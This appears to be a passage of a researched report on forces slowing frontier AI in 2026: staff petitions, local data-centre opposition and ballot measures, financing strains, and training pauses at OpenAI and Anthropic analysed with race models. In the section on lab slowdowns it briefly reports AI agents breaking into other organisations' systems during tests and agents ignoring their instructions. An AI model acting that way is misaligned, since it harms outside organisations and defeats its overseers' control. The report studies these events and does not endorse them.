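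Employees who act together are harder to replace, and they are also safer, since a company cannot easily punish most of its staff. This makes the first signatures the hardest to get. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated the problem with a simple model. Applied to a letter at a company with 100 employees, the model assumes that each employee will sign once enough others have. The first needs no earlier signatures, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99, so all 100 sign. If the second employee needs two earlier signatures instead of one, and nothing else changes, only the first employee signs.

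Two workforces with almost the same opinions can therefore produce very different petitions, and a short list of names does not prove that few people agree. The number of signatures also depends on whether employees can see what their colleagues think. Turner posted his objections in a DeepMind discussion channel, where more than 125 people reacted. He noted which of them had shown support, then wrote to them privately about the petition. Without such channels, each person is more likely to feel alone. Organisers can address this by keeping the names secret until enough people have signed, so that nobody takes a risk for a letter that fails.

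Microsoft's job offer made the OpenAI threat believable, but an offer like that is much less use to people who want AI to slow down. Other AI companies will readily hire researchers who are angry with their employer, but few employers will pay them as well to stop developing AI. Staff therefore bargain most effectively for things a rival lab would also give them, such as a favourite chief executive or better pay, and least effectively for a halt to the work. To slow frontier AI development, researchers at several labs would all have to refuse to do the work at the same time. Turner told NDTV that even if OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped, another company would soon take their place, and that only coordination within the United States and then with China would solve the problem.

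Shares usually discourage staff from pressing their company to slow down. An employee who leaves gives up any unvested shares, which at a fast-growing lab can be worth far more than a year's salary. Vested shares also give staff a reason to want the company to grow quickly. Anthropic floated on the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so its employees can now watch the share price react to bad news about safety. Once they can sell, though, some may become rich enough to resign without worrying about money.

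Secrecy agreements can silence employees even after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the press exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI dropped it and released former employees from the promise. The next month, 13 current and former employees of leading labs called on the companies to give up such agreements, set up anonymous ways to report risks and stop punishing people who spoke out.

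Since January 2026, California has barred large AI developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, and has required the companies to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection against retaliation mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so engineers who train the models may have less protection. No employee has a legal right to be paid if they refuse to train a new model.

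## Opposition to data centres and the cost of building them

People who live near a proposed data centre can often get their council to refuse it a permit, whereas AI company staff have no legal power to stop a training run. In the United States, cities and counties control how owners use land, and states regulate much of the electricity supply. A refusal takes away compute that a lab might have used. If refusals become common, lenders and shareholders may also hesitate to fund data centres, even in places that want them.

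In August 2026, 75 per cent of Americans polled said they would oppose a data centre near their home, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). A year earlier, they were about evenly split.

### What residents object to

Electricity bills are the most common complaint. A utility may build new lines and power stations for a data centre and spread the cost over all its customers. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune (2026), said the cost goes to "the people, the consumers of the utility". Before the November election, the organiser Jamil Davis asked voters in northern Florida about the problems in their lives. He said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that bills and data centres came up almost every time. People also worry about the water used for cooling, noise from fans and generators, and the loss of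 open land.

Very little of this opposition concerns the risk that advanced AI might escape human control. Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, tracks local campaigns, and its *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists their common themes as utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, but the poll asked about the two together. General distrust of AI may make people less willing to tolerate a noisy data centre nearby, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

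Opponents' motives matter because residents who object to noise have no reason to treat a site for training frontier AI differently from one that stores photographs. In February 2026 the council in New Brunswick, New Jersey, blocked a proposed 27,000-square-foot data centre, which would have been far too small for frontier training.

Companies can also pay to remove a local objection. In July a committee of the House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres cover their own grid upgrades, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). If electricity bills stop rising, much of the opposition might fade, but cheaper electricity would not reassure people who fear the AI itself. Concessions don't always work. The developers of a $13.5 billion project near Port St. Lucie, Florida, offered to supply their own water and to set the buildings back out of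 drivers' sight, but they still lost a planning vote and withdrew in February 2026, according to Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026).

### Cancelled, postponed or moved

The best-known totals mix projects that are dead with projects that are merely late. Three organisations keep separate counts:

| Source of count | Period | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
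| Data Center Watch | About two years to early 2025 | Blocked | – | $18 billion |
| Data Center Watch | About two years to early 2025 | Delayed | – | $46 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | 2024 | Cancelled | 6 | – |
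| Heatmap | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| Heatmap | January–March 2026 | Cancelled | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | – | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The 2025 total from Data Center Watch comes from Fortune. Data Center Watch's later figures come from its *Q1 2026* (2026) and from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The news outlet Heatmap's yearly counts come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

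Heatmap's estimate of cancelled investment in the third quarter of 2026 is twice Relae's. Only about 60 per cent of projects disclose how much they plan to spend, so any total in dollars is rough. Relae's count of cancelled projects, which rose to 16 from seven a year earlier, is easier to interpret. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that councils refused seven of the 16, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five.

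Data Center Watch's first report classed 28 per cent of the disputed investment as blocked and the rest as delayed, but the line between the two is often unclear. For example, the council in Menomonie, Wisconsin, rewrote its zoning rules after protests against a $1.6 billion project. The developer must now submit a new application, so the project is on hold but not formally cancelled (UA.News, *Menomonie, US, suspends $1.6 billion data center project*).

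None of these totals separates out projects that moved. If a company loses a site in one county and builds the same data centre in the next, the totals include the cancellation even though the company still gets the compute, perhaps some months late. Developers also often pursue several sites for one project, so some cancelled proposals would not have been built anyway.

Heatmap counted at least $260 billion of cancelled data centre projects in the first nine months of 2026 (*Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI that year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a big project spreads its cost over several years. If the cancelled projects would have taken four years to build, they represent about $65 billion a year, or 8 per cent of that spending. But if cancellations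 continued at the third-quarter rate, they would reach $520 billion in a year, and developers would find it much harder to replace the lost sites.

### Texas, New York and the November votes

State governments can stop far more construction than a single town can. In July 2026 New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium of its kind. In August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit of data-centre projects. The city council of Jefferson, Texas, followed a few days later with a resolution against data centres (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

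Abbott's order pauses new grid connections, which is narrower than banning data centres. Data centres that are already connected can keep running, and a developer with its own power station might not need the grid. The order also delays projects rather than refusing them, so many of the projects it holds up do not appear in Heatmap's count of cancellations. Abbott lost his seat in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who has called for an immediate moratorium, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The pause could therefore become stricter when she takes office in January.

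On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings on large industrial projects. Across all the measures, 77 per cent of voters voted for the restrictive side.

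Other counts differ slightly. Much of the press relied on *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker that the polling firm Redbud Consulting built from Ballotpedia's list, county election offices and local news. It includes advisory questions as well as binding ones, and sorts every answer into "restrict" or "allow" so that differently worded questions can be added up. Reports based on it gave 45 measures on election night and 44 successful restrictions later. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia counted measures from the whole of 2026, and that 46 of the 47 decided by 4 November favoured limits. In every count, the industry won only in Harwood.

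Not all of the 40 victories were outright bans. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five towns there that banned all data centres and four that banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Some measures elsewhere last just 180 days. A Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (The New Republic, 2026).

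A 25-megawatt cap excludes any site large enough for frontier training, since the largest campuses use about a gigawatt, or 40 times as much. But the towns that voted cover little of the country, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. A statewide 25-megawatt limit in Ohio would matter much more. Campaigners failed to get one on the 2026 ballot but may try again.

After the election, some Democrats due to take leading posts in the new House of Representatives called for a national moratorium. That would stop developers from moving to another state, but President Trump, who says communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor", could veto it.

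### From a refused permit to a cancelled chip order

Suppose an operator borrows $1 billion at 9 per cent to build a data centre, which it will rent to AI companies. It owes $90 million a year in interest and expects to earn $150 million a year after running costs. If the operator has spent the money and a dispute then delays the opening by a year, it must still pay the $90 million in interest with no income from the site.

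Lenders who think such disputes have become more likely will ask for a higher rate on the next loan. At 15 per cent, interest would use up the whole $150 million. Above that rate, the operator is better off not building, so it orders no chips and the chipmaker sells fewer.

The loss can then spread, because chipmakers also help to finance their customers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI, held stakes in private companies worth $47.9 billion and had guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, according to a note by the Indian brokerage JM Financial, reported by NDTV Profit (2026). If Nvidia's prospects worsened, it might back fewer of the small cloud companies that buy its chips, which would reduce its sales further. Fakti.bg (2026) describes the same danger of a vicious circle, in which falling share prices make finance harder to get and so delay more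 data centres.

By late November 2026 the cost of borrowing had risen sharply for the weakest companies. Bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, yielded almost 18 per cent, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The interest CoreWeave pays on those bonds stays the same, but the yield, which rises when a bond's price falls, indicates the return new lenders would want. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, also reached record prices for CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and even Alphabet, Google's parent company.

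A simple formula gives a sense of how worried lenders were. For a one-year loan, a lender breaks even with a safe investment when:

(1 + y)(1 − p) + R × p = 1 + r

Here y is the yield, p is the chance of default, R is what the lender recovers from each dollar after a default, and r is the return on the safe investment. With y at 18 per cent, r at 5 per cent and R at 40 cents, p is about 17 per cent, so lenders were pricing the bonds as if CoreWeave had up to a one in six chance of defaulting each year. They probably thought the true chance was lower, because lenders also want a higher return for taking the risk. The gap of 13 percentage points between the yield and the safe return is hundreds of times what divestment by a small group of investors could add.

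Share prices fell heavily too. The S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 4.4 per cent on 5 November, two days after the vote, while Nvidia lost 9.3 per cent and CoreWeave 9.8 per cent, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month Nvidia was 48 per cent below its 2026 peak and Oracle 60 per cent. By 27 November the main index of American chip shares had fallen 40.1 per cent from its peak and South Korea's Kospi, which depends heavily on memory-chip makers, 48.5 per cent, while the S&P 500 was down only 8.1 per cent. Shares in Anthropic, which was newly listed, also fell below their offer price.

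### Did the votes cause the fall?

The decline started before the election. The S&P 500 peaked on 6 October, and cloud companies such as CoreWeave were under pressure that month because of their debts. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, lost 5.5 per cent in the rout of 5 November, which left it 11.9 per cent below its October record, so it was already about 7 per cent below the record the day before.

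The market's reaction to the vote is also mixed evidence. On 4 November, when most of the local results were known, the Dow Jones index rose 3 per cent. Investors may have needed another day to consider what the Democrats' victory meant for data centres, but a delayed reaction is weak evidence. However, interest rates cannot easily explain the fall on 5 November, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped that day from 4.90 to 4.84 per cent. Interest rates probably did contribute over the whole month, since the yield reached 5.04 per cent.

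A shortage of permits should also affect companies differently from a shortage of money. If towns refuse new data centres, existing ones face less competition and can charge more, which National Law Review expects. Chipmakers would lose sales, but owners of working data centres would gain something. CoreWeave owns and leases many, yet its shares and bonds both fell. That suggests investors worried more about its debts and customers than about permits, although its plans also depend on opening new sites.

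The price of renting compute could help settle the question, because refused permits would push it up, whereas a financial squeeze might push it down. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies expected lower prices if the most speculative buyers dropped out, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026).

Doubts about returns were also widespread. In the September quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on buildings and equipment than they earned in cash from their operations. Axios, as reported by Fakti.bg, estimated that investment in AI infrastructure could reach $7 trillion by 2030, against revenue from it of at most $3.6 trillion. Current profits were not the concern, since Nvidia's revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion and analysts were still raising earnings forecasts.

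JM Financial listed three causes of the fall in share prices: "the political permission to build", the cost of money and the quality of the financing. Opposition probably contributed to the fall, but rising interest rates and heavy borrowing had already made the companies fragile. The same votes might have moved share prices very little in a year when credit was cheap.

### Spending that has not fallen yet

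Lower share prices affect the pace of AI only if companies build less. In May 2026 the rating agency Moody's expected six large American cloud companies to spend $785 billion on buildings and equipment that year and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. On 27 November, after the worst of the fall in share prices, JM Financial still forecast that the four largest would spend about $730 billion in 2026 and $935 billion in 2027, an increase of 28 per cent. Wood saw no compelling evidence that the boom had passed its peak.

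These forecasts could soon be out of date, because analysts often revise them only after companies announce their plans. The first firm guidance for 2027 is due with the companies' results in late January. The four largest can keep building for longer than CoreWeave can, since they have profitable businesses and borrow more cheaply. Frontier labs get much of their compute from these four, so a credit squeeze could ruin several smaller operators before it had much effect on frontier training.

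Even if opposition reduced data centre construction, it would take time to slow AI development. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and a lab then needs months to train a model there. A site that a council refused in the autumn of 2026 would probably have opened in late 2027 or 2028, so labs would have until then to look for a replacement.

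How much local refusals reduce total compute depends on what else is scarce. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data-centre projects due that year could be late, because of shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition. Suppose developers have proposed 20 gigawatts of data centres but can get equipment for only 10. If councils refuse 5 gigawatts, the remaining 15 are still enough to use all the equipment. Refusals reduce total compute only once fewer than 10 gigawatts of acceptable sites are left, although each move to a second-choice site causes delay and adds expense.

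In some areas, a grid connection takes five to seven years. Developers can avoid both that wait and a pause like Abbott's by using private power plants. An analyst told S&P Global that about 55 gigawatts of new power capacity alongside data centres was in the first stages of construction in North America. But many private plants burn gas, which gives residents another reason to object. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre drew protests over 59 gas turbines running without permits.

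Companies can also build abroad. Training suits this better than most computing because the data centre doesn't need to be near its users. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. But the US government controls exports of the best chips, so it could block such a move if it wanted a national moratorium to slow AI. Unless it did, American restrictions would partly shift compute to other countries.

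### Research or customers first?

Gan's model of the takeoff period allows a rough estimate of how much the cancellations so far could matter. If a lab had 8 per cent less compute throughout the period than it would have had without them, and still used half of its compute for capability research, the period would last about 18.5 months instead of 18. This is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because it assumes that nobody replaces the cancelled projects and that the loss also applies to chips already in use.

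If the lab protected its customers and took the whole loss out of research, research compute would fall by 16 per cent and the delay would be longer, at about a month. If the lab instead limited customers' use of its products, there would be no immediate delay, though lower revenue might leave it with fewer chips later.

Whether a lab short of compute would cut back on serving customers or on research probably depends on why compute is scarce. If it has plenty of money but too few sites, it can raise prices or ration use, and keep its researchers supplied so that it does not fall behind its rivals. If investors want their money back, it needs paying customers, and it can more easily postpone an experiment that might help in two years. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to spending $900.9 billion, about half of it over the next five years, or roughly $90 billion a year during that period.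 A lab with bills of that size would find it hard to turn customers away, so losing funding could slow research more than losing the same amount of compute to refused permits.

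## AI companies that slowed themselves in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic postponed training and product releases even though they had the chips, money and staff to proceed. By then, several AI companies had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Almost all public information about the slowdowns comes from the two companies, and outsiders have had little chance to check how much work stopped.

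### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of July | OpenAI | Some training, after the Hugging Face break-in |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Pre-training of a new model, for "more than a month" |
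| 30 November | Anthropic | The same pre-training, now for at least six weeks, and the general release of new frontier models |

OpenAI stopped the GPT-6.1 Astra rollout after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI described its September pause as having a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also said it had shifted 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to safety. If that is a share of all its compute and came entirely from capability research, Gan's model of the takeoff period implies a delay of about two and a half to five and a half weeks in 18 months. Safety knowledge would build up 21 to 37 per cent faster, because the model starts with only 5 per cent of compute on safety. If OpenAI instead took the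 compute from its customers, capability research would not slow down.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were that AI was starting to help build its own successors, and that a more capable system that behaved like the agents at Hugging Face could do far more damage. According to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026), he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on making AI do what people intend.

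The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists Amodei's proposals, which did not include a halt to training. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right.

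On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, which a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

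Anthropic also reassigned staff to safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The company had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

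The staff moves could slow Anthropic about as much as the delay. If having 1 per cent fewer researchers slows progress by 0.5 per cent, a company that reassigned 150 of its 1,000 capability researchers would progress about 8 per cent more slowly, losing about four weeks over a year. The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks. In Gan's model, a lab that did no capability research for the first six weeks of the takeoff period would finish only about two weeks late, because its compute would keep growing.

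Anthropic continued some capability research through smaller internal projects, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company also kept selling its existing products and had released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. Scripps News reported that the general release of new frontier models was now on hold, which affects customers more directly than it affects research.

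A few weeks before the second essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that METR had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. A lab working at twice last year's speed would still make about 1.77 times last year's progress if it stopped completely for six weeks.

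### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model during that time, once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He is trying to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds a better successor with no human involved.

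A wait costs a lab only the extra help it would have had from the new model, because it can keep using the old one. Suppose the new model would make capability research m times as fast as the old one does. A wait of w days then sets the lab back by:

w × (1 − 1/m) days

| Waiting period | Days lost if the new model speeds up research by 20% | Days lost if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 | 7 |
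| 60 days | 10 | 30 |
| 90 days | 15 | 45 |

The rule therefore has little effect while AI helps researchers only modestly, and a larger effect as AI helps more. It also limits how often the cycle can repeat. If AI could eventually build its successor in a day, a 14-day wait would allow about 24 generations a year, compared with four to six under the longer waits. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks even a 14-day wait would be effective against a runaway loop. That seems right for the fastest version of the loop, but 24 generations a year would leave people little time to understand any of them.

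The exemption for safety research could weaken the rule. Work that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, compares the wait to the written instructions that programmers give AI agents, which the agents sometimes ignore.

### A delay that outsiders cannot see

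People outside Anthropic never saw the original November date and may not see the new run begin. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The filing makes the claim more believable, since a company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus.

A postponed date still proves little about what would otherwise have happened. In the comments on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training other models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public deception. Both could be right, because a company might delay honestly at a time that also suits it.

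Evaluators working inside the company could examine its schedules and computing records. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the labs have not provided the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators also lack the power to stop anything. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that labs start by publishing who made each important decision, and how long they spend building a system compared with checking it. If Anthropic had published its planned date and its conditions for starting, the public could have seen the delay.

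### What shareholders made of it

Anthropic floated on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest flotation on record. It had warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. New models matter commercially because customers can switch to whichever company has the best one. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

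Anthropic's commitments to buy compute also put pressure on it to grow. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the news site The Information estimated that the company had signed agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. Anthropic's disclosed total was later $900.9 billion. At roughly $90 billion a year, six weeks of those commitments cost more than $10 billion. Most of that compute could still serve customers or run smaller experiments.

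Reports of Anthropic's share price appear to conflict mainly because they describe different moments. The company was worth as much as $2 trillion on its first day of trading, but about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, as AI shares in general fell. On 30 November, Tech Trenches reported a rise of about 7 per cent that morning, while ABC News reported that the shares closed up 15.9 per cent at $106.45, which puts the previous close at $91.88. The day's rise added about $200 billion to the company's value.

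Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, but the rise is poor evidence that they liked it. MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay. The essay also contained good commercial news, describing how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News reported that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day.

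Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors will not let AI companies slow down, because investors have already bet so much on speed. Anthropic's founders are hard to remove, since they hold a majority of the votes in most shareholder elections, so investors would have to act mainly through the share price. A lower price makes raising money more expensive and reduces what staff can get for their shares. A six-week delay hardly tests that pressure. Amodei's "extra year or two" would test it much better, particularly if a rival took Anthropic's customers in the meantime.

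### How far rivals undo one lab's delay

A delay at one lab holds back the frontier only until another lab catches up. If the leading lab is L weeks ahead of the next one and delays by d weeks, it holds the frontier back by the smaller of d and L. A six-week delay therefore holds the frontier back by six weeks if the lab leads by ten weeks, but by only two if it leads by two. A delay at a lab already behind the leader has no direct effect on the frontier. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic's delay could hold the frontier back for its full length, but a six-month delay probably could not.

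This assumes that rivals carry on as before, whereas Gan models what happens when they respond to one another. In the model, three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute to spend on capability research throughout the takeoff period. Safety gets a fixed 5 per cent and customers get the rest. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

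When they race, the three labs put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that sets this share at the level best for all three together, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Gan explains the gap by comparing how much a month's delay would reduce danger with the reduction a lab would need to accept the delay. When the labs race, one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard, the total danger over time, by 0.083. A lab that was impatient for profits and ignored the two thirds of the danger that falls on its rivals would still accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.0075. So impatience and selfishness about risk cannot explain such a fast race. The labs hurry because a month's delay also makes each of them less likely to win the prize.

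Gan adjusted the strength of that competition until racing labs in the model would choose a 50 per cent share, and did not measure how strong it actually is. The model therefore calculates how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race. If full-speed development carried less than about a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, no level of competition in the model would produce one. The 75 per cent chance, like the 18 months, comes from the AI Futures Project's example.

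The 69 months would also be close to a halt, since Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that the labs would spend only about 0.06 per cent of their compute on capability research. They would finish only because compute keeps doubling every six months, reaching about 2,900 times its starting level by the end. Few investors would fund that growth if companies had to do almost no capability research for nearly six years.

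The comparison between a common rule and a single lab's restraint depends less on the exact numbers. If one lab adopts the low share that a common rule would set, its rivals slow down only partly, because they still want the prize. The industry therefore gets only part of the reduction in risk that a rule binding every lab would bring. Adding more labs makes each one race harder, which is another drawback of founding a new company to compete with the existing ones. If every lab published its findings immediately, the race would disappear, since nobody could get ahead. But real companies keep some research private, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

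### An experiment with people who fall behind

Gan assumes that labs calculate their interests, but people in a race may also react to losing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers, who chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But the more often players chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every extra round had a one in five chance of being the last.

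The researchers' two preregistered predictions both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high, which would raise an even chance to about 65 per cent. Falling behind had a smaller effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 per cent, which would raise an even chance to about 57 per cent.

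The result on falling behind is fragile. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). It also seemed to disappear among players who had just chosen Unsafe. If anything, those players took slightly more risks when they were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them.

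An Unsafe choice in the game also endangered only the player who made it, whereas the main worry about an AI race is the danger to others. But the imitation result suggests that visible restraint could spread between rivals. It also suggests a danger for a company that slows down alone, because if Anthropic is behind in January, its own staff may be under the most pressure to cut corners.

### An accord without a speed limit

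On 29 September, Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, they promised four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties and lets each company decide how fast to develop AI. A speed limit would have contradicted President Trump's view that slowing down would let China win.

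The companies would also struggle to agree on a limit by themselves. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. Audits could make labs put more effort into safety, but this helps much less than a limit on speed. If a rule made every lab spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety but they kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Under a common limit on capability research, it would be 4 per cent.

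In his second essay, Amodei calls for a law to fill this gap. Besides the 60- to 90-day wait, the law would require companies to assess the risks before they train or use a new frontier model internally, and to admit outside testers and evaluators. The authorities could block a model that reached a given level of capability without adequate safeguards.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as one measure of a model's intelligence. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower.

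A shared measure could make a common rule easier to write, and Amodei welcomed the idea. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab might therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became much more capable.

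### China, lost ground and a closed club

Amodei himself gives the usual argument against going further. He calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay across the American industry would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a delay of a year or two would use up all of it unless Chinese labs also slowed down.

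Amodei wants to hold China back at the same time by restricting exports of advanced chips and making it harder to steal American models or train new ones on their answers. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows, because matching an existing system is different from advancing the frontier. An American slowdown would also slow Chinese labs if they mostly follow American ones, but it would let them take the lead if they can make the next advances on their own. Amodei also wants talks with China, but considers a far-reaching agreement unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other inspect their missile sites, although missiles are easier to count than training runs.

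Companies that slow down can also lose ground to domestic rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding models back, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Roger Dearnaley, a LessWrong reader, used hypothetical odds to defend Anthropic's decision to keep going. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well when Anthropic leads and only 60 per cent when another company does, Anthropic would make a bad outcome more likely by stopping alone. His argument depends on Anthropic really being safer, and every lab can believe that of itself. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei has promised to stop if AI cannot be built safely but has not explained why he expects to notice in time.

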